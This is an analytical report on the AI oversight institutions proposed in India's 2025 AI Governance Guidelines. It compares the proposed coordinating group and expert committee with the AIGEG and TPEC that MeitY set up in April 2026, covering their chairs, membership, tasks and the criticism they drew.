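# Oversight institutions proposed in India's 2025 AI Governance Guidelines

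## What did the 2025 Guidelines propose, and why new institutions instead of a new law?

On 5 November 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (the Guidelines), which advised against a separate AI law for the time being. The Guidelines recommended that ministries and regulators keep applying existing laws, with help from three bodies. An AI Governance Group (AIGG) would coordinate AI policy across the central government. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC) would brief the AIGG on new AI capabilities, risks and gaps in regulation. The AI Safety Institute (AISI), which the government had already set up, would get the resources to do safety research, test systems and draft standards. MeitY created the AIGG and the TPEC in April 2026, and renamed the AIGG the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG).

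The Guidelines are a committee's non-binding recommendations, so a company breaks no law by ignoring them. Some of the wording sounds stricter. The committee recommended, for example, that someone "mandate grievance redressal mechanisms" so that people harmed by an AI system have somewhere to complain. But a regulator could impose that requirement only under a power it already has or a new one that Parliament grants.

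Setting up a committee is much easier than passing a law. An Indian ministry can do it by office memorandum, a written administrative order that it issues itself without a vote in Parliament.

### The offices involved

MeitY is the central government's lead ministry for AI. It also runs the IndiaAI Mission, a funded programme for computing power, data, models, skills and safe AI, which includes the AISI. The Principal Scientific Adviser (PSA) is the government's chief science adviser, and the PSA's office serves the prime minister and the cabinet. By late 2024, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the government had asked the office to consult the ministries and give "strategic guidance" on AI regulation. NITI Aayog is the government's policy think tank. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government explainer with the same title as the Guidelines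 themselves, calls NITI Aayog the anchor institution for the national AI strategy.

Binding rules for particular industries mostly come from sectoral regulators, such as the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) for banking, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) for securities markets, and the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) for telecoms. Some of them had started work on AI before the Guidelines appeared. SEBI issued a consultation paper in June 2025 on the responsible use of AI in securities markets, and an RBI committee reported on AI in finance that August. The Guidelines adapted their seven principles, or "sutras", from the RBI committee's report: trust; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandability by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability.

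### Two years of drafting

The process began in 2023, when the government set up a high-level advisory group on AI under the PSA, with representatives of the relevant ministries. A subcommittee on AI governance followed, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras. The Guidelines say the PSA's group created the subcommittee, but the Centre for Internet & Society, an Indian research organisation, says MeitY created it on 9 November 2023.

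In March 2024, Mishra's *Govt panel for an inter-ministerial body to oversee AI regulation* cited unnamed sources who said that a committee drawn from several central ministries had already recommended a coordinating body. The committee's members wanted every ministry, not just MeitY, to have a role in regulating AI. Officials were less united on how much to regulate. One who had helped frame AI policy told the Carnegie Endowment that MeitY was "not doing enough" about the risks, and a member of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council had called in print for "proactive regulatory intervention".

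MeitY published the subcommittee's draft report on 6 January 2025 and asked for comments by 27 January. The consultation was extended to 27 February, according to IndiaAI, the government's AI portal. It drew more than 2,500 submissions from government bodies, universities, think tanks, industry associations, companies and individuals. In July 2025 MeitY formed a new drafting committee to go through them. According to Indian Infrastructure's *MeitY unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI mission*, an additional secretary at the ministry explained that AI was changing quickly and that someone had to review the comments and refine the text.

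The committee's membership was only partly new. Ravindran chaired this committee too, and two other members of the subcommittee, Debjani Ghosh of NITI Aayog and Sharad Sharma of the technology think tank iSPIRT, also joined it. The Guidelines list eleven people, five of whom held posts at MeitY or in its IndiaAI Mission. None of the eleven came from a sectoral regulator, although the committee later judged what regulators could manage.

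Ajay Kumar Sood, the PSA, unveiled the guidelines in New Delhi, according to the state broadcaster's report *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines* (News On AIR, 2025). S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, said there had been a "conscious and deliberate approach of not leading with regulation". Tech Policy Press' *India's new AI governance plan is much ado about nothing*, which is critical of the plan, quotes him and notes that the government could now present a governance framework at the AI Impact Summit, which India was to host in February 2026.

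### What changed after the January draft

The subcommittee had proposed a permanent Inter-Ministerial AI Coordination Committee, or Governance Group, to bring together the departments and regulators dealing with AI. Its members were to meet regularly, issue joint guidance and promote self-regulation. The members would include industry experts and academics as well as officials, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*. The PSA "could" head the committee, according to a Hindustan Times report reposted by the SFIT Library (2025).

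The subcommittee also wanted a Technical Secretariat inside MeitY, staffed by ministry officials, outside recruits, young professionals and consultants. The secretariat would map India's AI industry and identify gaps in oversight. It would seek voluntary transparency commitments from companies and study whether tools such as watermarks could help against deepfakes. It would also run a database of AI incidents, meaning malfunctions, discriminatory results, privacy violations and other harmful outcomes. Public bodies would have to report incidents from the start, while reporting would be voluntary for companies.

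The July committee kept the permanent coordinating body but changed most of the arrangements around it. It now suggested the PSA outright as chair. It limited the AIGG's suggested membership to ministries, departments, regulators and official advisory bodies, which removed the outside experts and left the TPEC to provide expertise. The committee also dropped the Technical Secretariat, in effect splitting its work between the TPEC, which would give policy advice, and the AISI, which would do the technical work. It kept the incident database but named no body to run the national version. Public bodies would no longer have a duty to report incidents, and the committee asked only that organisations be encouraged to report them.

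The legal plans also became narrower. In January, the subcommittee wanted a sub-group to suggest provisions for a proposed Digital India Act, a new statute for digital industries. The final Guidelines instead recommended targeted amendments to existing laws, including the Information Technology Act of 2000.

The stated priorities of governance changed between the January draft and the November Guidelines. In January, the subcommittee wrote that "harm mitigation should be the core regulatory principle". Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, found this closer to the European Union's AI Act than to the British approach, though she could not tell whether the subcommittee wanted a statute to enforce it. The November Guidelines state that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over "cautionary restraint". *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance*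 (2025), by the law firm AZB & Partners, presents the Guidelines as an attempt to put the January draft into operation. That description is about right for the coordinating body but less accurate for the order of priorities.

### The argument for coordinating instead of legislating

The 2025 Guidelines start from the principle that India should regulate the applications of AI, through the regulator for each field, rather than the underlying technology. The RBI would therefore oversee an AI model that scores borrowers, and SEBI would oversee a trading algorithm.

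The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage". It based this on its view of how serious the risks were at the time and on a review that matched existing statutes to harms. Someone who impersonates another person with a deepfake can be charged under the Information Technology Act or the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code. Training a model on personal data without consent falls under the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, and false advertising about what an AI product can do falls under the Consumer Protection Act. For discrimination by AI recruitment tools, the committee had to combine four separate acts, on disability, transgender rights, wages and caste.

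The committee thought existing laws left gaps and called for an urgent review of them. For example, AI models that read radiology images could reveal the sex of a foetus, and so help people get round the ban on sex-selective abortion. The committee also thought the Information Technology Act was out of date. The act's category of "intermediary" includes telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes, but it is unclear how it applies to a system that generates its own content. The act shields intermediaries from liability for third-party content only if they do not select or modify it, and the committee doubted that many generative systems would qualify.

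The case for relying on existing law has a further weakness: one of the main laws it relies on, the data protection act, was not yet in force when the committee wrote, because the government had still to issue the rules. The committee mentioned this but did not say that it weakened the case. In January the subcommittee had been more pessimistic about existing law. According to Mondaq's *Report on AI governance guidelines*, a legal summary of the draft, the subcommittee found that current law penalises deepfakes but offers no robust means of detecting or preventing them, and does not deal adequately with bias.

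Relying on existing laws to govern AI requires that the people who enforce them can handle it. AI cuts across sectors, but India has no lead regulator for emerging technologies. Regulators also have limited capacity, and officials often lack the technical knowledge to judge an AI purchase or manage its risks. The committee therefore recommended a "whole-of-government" approach, in which ministries, regulators and standards bodies make AI policy together. It also proposed a small permanent group to coordinate their work.

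The committee's list of risks helps to explain why it saw a problem of coordination. It named six kinds:

- malicious use, such as deepfakes or the poisoning of training data
- bias and discrimination, for instance in hiring
- transparency failures, such as using personal data without consent
- systemic risks, including disruption from market concentration or geopolitical instability
- loss of control over AI systems
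- threats to national security, from cyberattacks on infrastructure to lethal autonomous weapons

No single Indian ministry or regulator covers all of that. The Competition Commission handles market concentration, and the Ministry of Home Affairs handles border security. Loss of control could occur almost anywhere. The committee's example is high-speed trading, where human supervisors are too slow to intervene and automatic circuit breakers are needed instead. The committee based these categories on a 2024 Carnegie India paper by Shatakratu Sahu and Amlan Mohanty, who was also a committee member. It also said that children and women need special protection.

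### Facts, judgements and the missing step

Some of these premises are facts. The statutes exist, AI is in use in banking, medicine and telecoms, and India had no single regulator for emerging technology in November 2025. It did have a lead ministry, because the Guidelines make MeitY responsible for the "overall adoption and regulation of AI systems", so the gap was narrower than "no single regulator" implies. The claim about weak capacity could also be measured, but the committee gave no figures for the staff, budget or technical skills of any regulator.

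Other premises are judgements. A law that covers a harm may still fail to deter it, as the committee conceded when it made its case depend on "timely and consistent enforcement". The view that the risks were low enough to wait is also a judgement, and little Indian evidence supports it. The same document asked for an incident database because India needed to collect data on the harm AI was causing. The committee preferred a light regime because it believed India's first goal "at this stage" was to use AI for growth, inclusion and competitiveness.

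The choice of a coordinating group over a regulator rests mainly on the belief that binding, AI-specific rules would slow adoption more than they would prevent harm. The other arguments, that AI cuts across sectors, that regulators are short of expertise and that nobody is in the lead, would support a new AI regulator at least as well. A contributor to the Indian School of Business (ISB) blog draws that conclusion and calls for an independent body that could inspect algorithms, certify high-risk systems and impose fines, in place of responsibility divided among ministries. Coordination can stop two regulators from issuing contradictory rules but does not give either of them engineers, which is why the committee also asked for training programmes and a better-resourced AISI.

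The Internet Governance Project's *India's report on AI governance guidelines development* (2025), a submission on the January draft, makes a respectable case for a strong form of that belief. It argues that "AI" is a marketing term for many kinds of software and that the danger depends on the product. It says medical diagnosis software should be reviewed like drugs and navigation software like aircraft, whereas a general AI law would lump them together. The group therefore liked the idea of an inter-ministerial committee, though it wanted "appropriate checks and balances" on the committee and its secretariat. Sridhar also accepted the need for coordination but objected to relying on voluntary commitments. She argued that companies might do the bare minimum and that citizens would have no effective obligations to invoke against them.

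The government could also have used a law to create an institution. Japan did this in May 2025 with an AI law that set up an AI Strategy Center and relied on non-binding guidelines for the rest. A similar short statute could have given the AIGG a legal footing without placing any new duties on companies. The Guidelines mention the Japanese law in an annexe surveying other countries but do not discuss it as an option for India.

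The Guidelines do not rule out legislation. Their Action Plan lists legal amendments as a medium-term task and new laws for emerging risks as a long-term one. However, the Guidelines set no date for reconsidering whether a new law is needed, and they do not specify what level of harm would justify one. A parliamentary committee later wanted the government to explore a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*.

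## What is the coordinating group for, and how does the real one differ from the proposal?

Until India has an AI law, it depends on the coordinating group to get ministries and regulators to act together. The AIGEG that MeitY set up has all the tasks of the proposed AIGG and three more, but its membership is quite different. A minister chairs it, although the drafting committee had intended a scientist to, and it includes none of the regulators on the committee's list.

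### The committee's design

The committee wanted a small, permanent body to "develop and oversee India's position and strategy on AI governance". In MeitY's Guidelines it described the AIGG as a decision-making body and suggested five functions:

- coordinating policy across ministries, departments and regulators, and overseeing issues that cut across sectors
- reviewing existing mechanisms and issuing guidelines, so that firms answer for how they comply with Indian law
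- overseeing national initiatives on AI governance, public and private
- promoting responsible innovation and useful applications of AI in key sectors
- studying new risks, gaps in regulation and the need to amend laws

Each regulator would remain responsible for its own field, and the AIGG would deal with issues that no single regulator's field covered.

Suppose a telecom company trains a model on its customers' phone records and sells the resulting credit scores to banks. TRAI has an interest because of the phone records, the RBI because of the loans, and the Data Protection Board, which enforces the data protection act, because the customers may not have consented. The three could easily give the company different answers about what it has to tell its customers. If they sat on one committee, they could agree on a single answer.

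The committee's suggested membership fits that purpose. The PSA would chair the group, with members from MeitY, the Ministry of Home Affairs, the Ministry of External Affairs, the Department of Science and Technology, the Department of Telecommunications, NITI Aayog and the PSA's own office. The list also included five regulators (TRAI, the Competition Commission, the Data Protection Board, the RBI and SEBI), the Indian Council of Medical Research, and the University Grants Commission, which oversees universities. It named fourteen institutions and ended with "etc.", which is a lot for a small body. The committee called the list illustrative, so MeitY could depart from it without breaking any commitment.

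The plan had included regulators since the January draft. Departments and regulators were each examining AI on their own, and the Internet Governance Project expected a joint committee to help them reach a common understanding of it. That benefit depends on the regulators taking part.

The PSA was a natural choice of chair because the government had already asked the PSA's office for advice on AI regulation. The PSA also runs neither MeitY nor the IndiaAI Mission, so would have had less of a stake in the programmes under discussion.

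### The group that MeitY set up

MeitY created the AIGEG on 13 April 2026 with a short office memorandum, *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026). The memorandum lists ten seats and nine terms of reference, or official tasks. The Minister of Electronics and IT chairs the group, MeitY's minister of state (a junior minister) is vice chair, and MeitY's secretary (its top civil servant) is the convener.

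The other seven members are the PSA, the Chief Economic Adviser, the chief executive of NITI Aayog, the secretaries of three departments (Telecommunications, Economic Affairs, and Science and Technology) and a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, which staffs the government's top security council. A deputy secretary at MeitY signed the order with the approval of the minister, whom the order names as chair.

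| | AIGG, as proposed in November 2025 | AIGEG, as constituted in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | PSA | Minister of Electronics and IT |
| Vice chair and convener | None suggested | Minister of state; secretary of MeitY |
| Size | At least 14 institutions, on an illustrative list | 10 seats |
| Ministries and departments | MeitY, Home Affairs, External Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications | MeitY, Economic Affairs, Science and Technology, Telecommunications |
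| Advisory bodies and advisers | NITI Aayog, PSA's office | NITI Aayog, PSA, Chief Economic Adviser |
| Security staff | None, apart from Home Affairs | National Security Council Secretariat |
| Regulators and similar bodies | TRAI, Competition Commission, Data Protection Board, RBI, SEBI, medical research council, universities commission | None |
| Industry, academia and civil society | None | None |
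| Tasks | An overall purpose and five functions | The same six, plus three on deployment and jobs |

The committee said it wanted a small body, and the ten-seat AIGEG is closer to that than the committee's own list. Its seats are also more concentrated. MeitY holds three, and the finance ministry holds two because the Chief Economic Adviser and the Department of Economic Affairs are both part of that ministry.

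### Who lost a seat

The first change outsiders noticed was the absence of the regulators. In April 2026, Nadkarni wrote in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, that leaving out TRAI, the Competition Commission, the Data Protection Board, the RBI and SEBI had "raised questions about the comprehensiveness of the governance architecture".

The government's IndiaAI portal partly answers this by describing the AIGEG as a way to keep policy, implementation and oversight aligned across sectors while regulators retain their roles in their own fields. The order indeed takes no powers away from the RBI or SEBI. But the Guidelines had already left those powers with the regulators, and the committee still suggested seats for them on the group.

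Some regulators have a parent department on the AIGEG that could speak for them. The Department of Telecommunications deals with TRAI, Economic Affairs deals with SEBI, and MeitY is the parent ministry of the Data Protection Board. The Competition Commission has no such department because it comes under the Ministry of Corporate Affairs, which has no seat. The health and education ministries have no seats either, so the medical research council and the universities commission are in the same position.

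A parent department is a poor substitute for the regulator itself. Governments set up regulators partly so that those bodies can reach different conclusions from ministries, and a telecom official passing on TRAI's view may disagree with it. In the credit-score example, the AIGEG could discuss the telecom company's model without hearing directly from any of the three bodies that would have to act.

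The Ministry of Home Affairs handles internal security and leads the central government's work on cybercrime, including much of the harm from deepfakes. The National Security Council Secretariat can cover some of this, particularly cyberattacks and military uses, but it is a coordinating staff and does not run police forces.

Why External Affairs was dropped is harder to explain. The Guidelines made that ministry responsible for India's diplomacy on AI governance, and one of the AIGEG's tasks is to develop India's "position and strategy". If that includes India's position abroad, the ministry has no permanent role in developing the position it has to negotiate.

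### Six tasks from the Guidelines

MeitY copied the committee's five functions into the order almost word for word. It added a sixth term of reference from the committee's statement of the AIGG's overall purpose, which concerned India's position and strategy.

The order kept the proposal's wording but changed the group's membership, which changes what some of the terms mean. The AIGEG must still coordinate policy across "ministries, departments and sectoral regulators". The regulators would have helped make that policy as members under the proposal, but under the order they are among the bodies that the AIGEG coordinates. Vikaspedia's *India establishes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG) for unified national strategy*, on a government information portal, still presents the aim as getting ministries, departments, regulators and advisory bodies to follow one national strategy.

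The second task, issuing guidelines to hold firms accountable, is the closest the AIGEG comes to dealing with companies directly. It overlaps with the guidance the committee wanted the AI Safety Institute (AISI) and similar bodies to publish on how existing laws apply to AI. The order does not specify who should write which guidance, so a company could reasonably expect guidance on the same question from the AIGEG, the AISI and its own regulator.

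The AIGEG's third and fourth tasks, overseeing AI governance initiatives and promoting the use of AI, are in tension. The committee, not MeitY, proposed this combination, and it fits the Guidelines' preference for innovation over restraint. The tension matters more in the AIGEG than it would in a group that only coordinated, because one of the new tasks requires the AIGEG to decide which uses of AI should wait.

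The fifth task, studying risks and gaps in the law, could lead to legislation. Within weeks of the order, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported that the AIGEG was set to advocate a unified legal framework for AI companies, including developers of large language models.

### Three tasks from the Economic Survey

The word "Economic" in the group's name reflects a different document, the finance ministry's annual review of the economy, called the Economic Survey, which the Chief Economic Adviser's team writes. The January 2026 edition's chapter *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India* proposed a second body, an AI Economic Council.

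The economists argued that AI makes capital more productive relative to labour, especially in white-collar services, so firms that want to cut costs have a reason to replace people who do routine work. India has a very large workforce and many such jobs. If firms adopt AI too quickly, they may displace workers faster than the rest of the economy can absorb them, but if they hold back to protect jobs, they may get stuck at low productivity. The economists concluded that the government had to manage the pace of adoption and called this one of the council's most urgent responsibilities.

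Their statistical evidence came from the United States, which they chose because its service-heavy labour market is closest to the frontier of AI adoption. They modelled employment among non-supervisory workers in professional, business and information services from March 2016 to July 2025, allowing for wages, interest rates, prices and output. They tested whether the relationship between output and employment changed after December 2022, when generative AI tools were becoming prominent, and found that output growth came with less employment growth than before. They found almost no such change in the rest of the private sector.

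The economists said that this did not show that AI was the cause. Their method would also pick up anything else that affected those industries after 2022, such as the end of the pandemic hiring boom in technology. They also cited studies from the United States and Denmark that found little disruption so far. This evidence is weak support for slowing down AI in India, but better support for measuring its effects there early, which is most of what they proposed.

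MeitY turned three of the council's jobs into terms of reference for the AIGEG, with small changes of wording:

- **A ten-year roadmap for deploying AI.** The council would have worked with private firms to identify the kinds of jobs affected, the places where "displacement" would be most concentrated, and how many jobs AI would automate or augment (help a worker to do). The AIGEG is to work with "industry and other stakeholders", and the order refers to "impacts" where the economists wrote "displacement".
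- **Sorting AI uses into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer".** The economists wrote that the council "may be empowered" to do this, according to how ready the country was in data, skills, law and its capacity to help workers adjust. The order makes it a task and keeps the same four tests.
- **Assessing the effects on jobs before AI arrives.** The AIGEG must also prepare plans to limit the damage and help workers move. The economists wanted such plans to allow for India's informal work, mix of skills, regional differences and limited safety nets. The order keeps everything on that list except the safety nets.

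MeitY's order omits most of what the economists proposed. The omitted proposals called for every major AI deployment to show a credible route to a net social and economic benefit, for policy on skills to have equal standing with policy on technology, and for "strict lines" around surveillance, the monitoring of workers, discrimination and opaque decisions. The order also omits their suggestion that companies publish transparency reports and register AI products, so that the government could track how fast AI was spreading, and their proposal that the council guard against students letting language models do their thinking for them.

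The biggest departure from the proposal is that the council does not exist. The economists described the council as "separate from the Governance Council" and also supported MeitY's proposed AIGG, so they evidently wanted two bodies. According to Rediff's *India Forms AI Governance Body Led by Ashwini Vaishnaw*, the official statement said that the AIGEG "gives formal effect to institutional recommendations" in both the Guidelines and the Survey. This is a fair description of the AIGEG's tasks, but it leaves out that MeitY merged the two proposed bodies into one.

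Merging the two councils removes the risk that they would give firms conflicting advice. It also lets the Chief Economic Adviser, whose team proposed the economic council, argue for caution from inside the group that sets AI policy. But the ministry that promotes AI now also chairs the body that is supposed to slow AI down where necessary. And the ministries for labour, skills and education have no seats, although all three new tasks at least partly concern jobs.

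### One AI use and the four tests

The order includes no example of how the sorting would work, but a hypothetical case would be a large bank that wants an AI voice agent to handle most of its customer calls.

The bank has years of recorded calls in Hindi and English but few in smaller languages such as Santali. The agent would probably work well for most customers and badly for some of those who most need help by phone.

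A bank needs skilled staff to test the agent, notice when it gives wrong information about a loan and take over difficult calls. A large bank can hire them, but a small rural bank might struggle to.

Existing rules on banking, consumer protection and personal data cover much of what the agent would do. It is less clear whether the bank or the model's developer should pay when the agent misleads a customer. The Guidelines list clear liability rules as work still to do.

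According to *India's AI group is a coordination committee* (2026), a column in ThePrint, call centres used to hire hundreds of thousands of graduates a year and already face "structural compression". If the bank's staff are concentrated in a few cities with little similar work nearby, the voice agent does badly on the labour adjustment test.

So the agent passes on skills, mostly passes on data and law, and fails on labour. If the weakest result decides, the AIGEG should label it "defer". If the AIGEG weighs the four results together, "pilot" looks more sensible. The bank could then try the agent on English calls in one city and keep its staff while it measures the results. The order does not specify which method applies, who would do the assessment, or whether the label would cover this bank, all banks or every voice agent in the country. Even a "defer" label would not by itself stop the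 bank, because the order is not a law.

The four tests also measure whether a system is ready to deploy, not whether it is dangerous. A police force that wants to use facial recognition on crowds might have plenty of photographs, a supplier with trained engineers, no law that clearly forbids the system and few employees who would lose their jobs, so the tests could result in "deploy". Yet the same Survey chapter named facial recognition and predictive policing among the uses where restrictions could be non-negotiable, and gave the AI safety institute the job of drawing those boundaries. MeitY adopted the four tests, which protect workers, but left out the accompanying "strict lines" that would have protected people from the system itself.

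The legal test could make up for some of this if the AIGEG treated a missing safeguard as a reason to wait. The Guidelines also recommend a separate framework for classifying AI by risk, which could be used alongside the readiness labels, but the order does not connect the two.

### A minister in the chair

Neither the order nor IndiaAI's account of it explains why a minister replaced the PSA. IndiaAI does promise "faster coordination" and "clearer decision-making", and a minister can plausibly deliver more of both than the PSA, who can only advise. The minister can commit MeitY's staff and money immediately. A minister in the cabinet can also argue a dispute there.

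The best argument for having a politician chair the AIGEG comes from one of its critics. A retired senior civil servant from Punjab wrote in ThePrint that coordination without coercive authority "produces reports, not results". In this view, the AIGEG could not make a reluctant ministry rebuild its training programmes or reverse a government purchase that eliminated jobs. The columnist therefore wanted the prime minister to chair a "Supreme AI Council", with an expanded AIGEG carrying out its decisions under it. If authority is what counts, a minister is a better chair than a scientific adviser but still doesn't have enough power.

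The membership list supports that view. Of the nine other members, only the minister of state and MeitY's secretary work under the chair. The secretaries for telecommunications, economic affairs and science answer to other ministers. Nadkarni notes that the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, also runs the railways and the information and broadcasting ministry, which widens the chair's reach a little, although neither ministry has its own seat. The columnist does understate the AIGEG's rank by saying that an official at joint secretary level convenes it. Under the order, the convener is MeitY's secretary, who is considerably more senior.

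The case against a minister is about independence, and critics made it before the AIGEG existed. In The Wire's *Green Light for AI, Orange for Rights*, published in November 2025, the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights organisation, welcomed the proposed bodies as a gain in coordination and state capacity. But it objected that they all lay within MeitY's "administrative orbit" and had no independent legal mandate, no guaranteed resources and no clear power to halt harmful uses of AI, especially by the state. It also objected that the design reserved no seats for civil society or affected communities.

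The foundation's criticism was a little harsh on the AIGG, whose proposed chair came from outside MeitY. It fits the AIGEG better, because MeitY's minister now chairs the group and MeitY's secretary convenes it. The AIGEG might also have to question national programmes that include the ministry's own IndiaAI Mission.

RegHorizon (2025), in a joint comment on the January draft, warned about regulatory capture, in which a body serves the interests it should be supervising. It feared that AI projects run by the government or large technology companies would get preferential treatment, and suggested an oversight body that included academics, industry and civil society. Outside members could at least object when the government assessed its own projects, though they would not fully prevent capture, since industry representatives have interests of their own.

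The PSA would not have been very independent either. The government appoints the PSA, and the AIGG would have had no more legal basis than the AIGEG has. But the PSA would have been at some distance from MeitY's programmes, which might also have made it easier to include regulators. The RBI and SEBI are supposed to decide without instructions from ministers, and joining a committee under a minister could make that separation less clear. MeitY may have had a good reason to leave them off once the minister became chair, but it gave none in the order, and it could have invited them as observers.

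The change of chair seems defensible because a minister gives the AIGEG political weight that the PSA lacked, though it also makes the group somewhat less independent of MeitY. Leaving out the regulators seems unjustified. The Guidelines rely on them to apply existing law to AI, and without them the group will find it harder to learn where that law is failing.

The column in ThePrint also criticised the lack of permanent seats for industry, academia, and the ministries of defence and education. The education ministry's absence is the most serious gap, because so much of the AIGEG's new work is about preparing people for different jobs. The National Security Council Secretariat can advise on some defence questions, and MeitY put industry and academic members on the separate expert committee.

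### What the order leaves out

Digital India's official announcement, *Government Constitutes AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)*, calls the AIGEG India's "central institutional mechanism" for developing and coordinating AI governance policy. The order establishing the group does not set how often it meets, how many members must attend or how they decide when they disagree. As written, the order does not prevent the three MeitY members from meeting alone and issuing a decision in the group's name.

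Some of the order's gaps matter little, because a group of senior officials can work out its own procedures, but others are more serious. The order provides no budget or staff, although a ten-year roadmap of job losses by occupation and region would require a great deal of survey work. It sets no deadline for any of the nine tasks. The committee had wanted a permanent body whose membership the government would review periodically, but the order mentions neither permanence nor review. It also does not mention the expert committee that is supposed to advise the AIGEG.

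The order also does not require the AIGEG to publish its agendas, minutes or decisions. This is a particular problem for the "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" labels, because a bank has to know the label to plan around it, and employees can't challenge an assessment of their jobs that they haven't seen.

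## Who advises the coordinating group, and on what?

The AIGEG consists of two ministers and eight senior officials, so it needs advice on what new AI systems can do and where the law is inadequate. MeitY set up a committee, the TPEC, on the same day to provide this advice. The TPEC has six members: MeitY's secretary, two professors and representatives of three industry bodies. No seat is reserved for a lawyer or a security specialist, although the Guidelines called for expertise in both fields.

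### What the drafting committee wanted

In MeitY's Guidelines, the drafting committee proposed a small group of experts who would brief the coordinating group on four subjects:

- new and emerging capabilities of AI
- potential risks and gaps in regulation
- developments in AI policy abroad
- India's diplomacy on AI governance

The guidelines' passage on AI incidents also suggests that law enforcement agencies could work with the TPEC and the AISI to decide how to use incident reports in risk frameworks for telecom networks, energy grids and nuclear plants.

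The Guidelines left MeitY to choose the experts but listed five fields they might come from: research in frontier technologies; engineering, including machine learning and data science; law and public policy on emerging technologies; public administration; and national security, including law enforcement. The mix suits the four subjects, which require some experts who can judge whether a new model does what its developer claims and others who know whether an existing law already covers the consequences.

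### Six seats

MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026) created the committee. The order is dated 13 April 2026, and the ministry announced it five days later. MeitY's secretary chairs the TPEC. Its two academic members are Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who chaired the committee that drafted the guidelines, and Rajat Moona, a computer scientist who directs IIT Gandhinagar.

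The other three seats belong to organisations:

- **NASSCOM**, the National Association of Software and Service Companies, represents India's software and IT services industry.
- **DSCI**, the Data Security Council of India, is an industry body for data protection and cybersecurity. NASSCOM founded it.
- **MAIT**, the Manufacturers' Association for Information Technology, represents makers of electronics and IT hardware.

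MeitY copied the TPEC's terms of reference from the Guidelines almost word for word. The order still says the TPEC will advise the "AI Governance Group", a name that MeitY had dropped in its other order of the same date. The wrong name has no practical effect, but because MeitY copied the terms, they omit deployment and jobs, the subjects of three tasks the AIGEG had gained.

One of the TPEC's terms of reference is to help the AIGEG "perform its functions effectively", which is broad enough to include the new tasks. The committee's members are less obviously suited to them. No seat is for a labour economist, although the AIGEG can consult the Chief Economic Adviser. Officials also told Aryan that the AIGEG would concentrate funding on a few uses of AI in healthcare, agriculture and education, and would look for measurable results within 12 to 18 months. The TPEC has no doctor or agricultural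 scientist to advise on which uses are likely to work.

MeitY could add such people with another memorandum. No order changing the membership had surfaced by early December 2026.

### Which fields have no seat

| Field in the Guidelines | Closest match on the TPEC |
|---|---|
| Research and development in frontier technologies | Ravindran and Moona |
| Engineering, machine learning and data science | Ravindran and Moona |
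| Law and public policy on emerging technologies | No seat of its own; the industry bodies work on policy |
| Public administration | MeitY's secretary |
| National security, including law enforcement | No seat of its own; DSCI works on cybersecurity |

The Guidelines introduced the five fields with "such as", so MeitY did not have to fill every one. Its announcement, which appears in FinTech BizNews' *TPEC To Support India's AI Governance Architecture* (2026), nevertheless describes the committee's members as experts from academic research, the technology industry and "digital policy". No seat is for an independent policy specialist, so "digital policy" presumably refers to the secretary or the people the industry bodies send.

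The table is a little uncertain because the order does not name the representatives who will fill those three seats. NASSCOM could send a technology lawyer, but that lawyer would be there to represent software companies, not to advise the government on what the law should be. Independent lawyers were easy to find. Rahul Matthan, for example, a partner at the law firm Trilegal, had served on the drafting committee. Of the eleven people on that committee, only Ravindran has a seat on the TPEC in his own name.

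The advisory body has no security specialist, but this matters less because the National Security Council Secretariat has a seat on the AIGEG itself. The lack of policing expertise is a bigger gap. The Ministry of Home Affairs is not on the AIGEG, so neither the group nor its advisory body has a member whose main work is investigating crime. That makes it harder to carry out the drafting committee's plan for using incident reports.

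A similar problem is that the TPEC has no diplomat, although it is expected to advise on India's positions in the G20, the Global Partnership on AI and talks with individual countries, according to Tech Observer's *MeitY Forms Expert Panel to Guide India's AI Governance Framework* (2026). The Ministry of External Affairs also has no seat on the AIGEG. Both bodies can consult the ministry, but neither order requires them to.

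### Industry's half of the committee

Published criticism has mostly concerned the AIGEG or the earlier proposals, but several of the arguments apply to the TPEC too.

Industry holds three of the six seats, which is the most obvious concern. Tech Observer considers the membership a balance between academic expertise and industry's perspective, and there is a reasonable case for that view. Companies know how they build and sell AI systems, and they can often tell when a proposed rule would be unworkable, which a committee of professors might miss.

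However, an industry association exists to represent its members. If the AIGEG asked whether a developer should pay when its model gives dangerous medical advice, half of the people answering would speak for industries whose companies might have to pay. The order does not require members to declare their interests or step aside from a discussion. NASSCOM founded DSCI, so the three industry seats may also bring less variety than three unrelated organisations would.

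Nobody on the TPEC represents the patients in that example. DAU and RegHorizon's (2025) warning about regulatory capture concerned the proposed Technical Secretariat, whose policy work the TPEC took over. They wanted an oversight body to include academia, industry and civil society, but the TPEC includes only the first two.

Outside the TPEC, NASSCOM does talk to civil society groups. In June 2026, it and a project of the UN human rights office held a closed-door consultation in New Delhi that included such groups. According to IANS's *Nasscom calls for practical implementation of AI governance* (2026), the participants discussed how to build human rights and safety into decisions about deploying AI. This contact is useful but a weak replacement for a seat on the TPEC, because civil society groups cannot correct NASSCOM's account of their views if they aren't present when the TPEC discusses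 its advice.

Views within industry also differ. The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), a trade group that says it represents small developers, wrote to the AIGEG in July 2026 and offered to be a "resource to TPEC". *Perspectives of the Association for Competitive Technology* (2026) warned that regulatory sandboxes, which let firms try out products under a regulator's supervision, could shut out small companies. A five-person start-up usually lacks the compliance staff that a large firm has to handle the entry criteria and reports.

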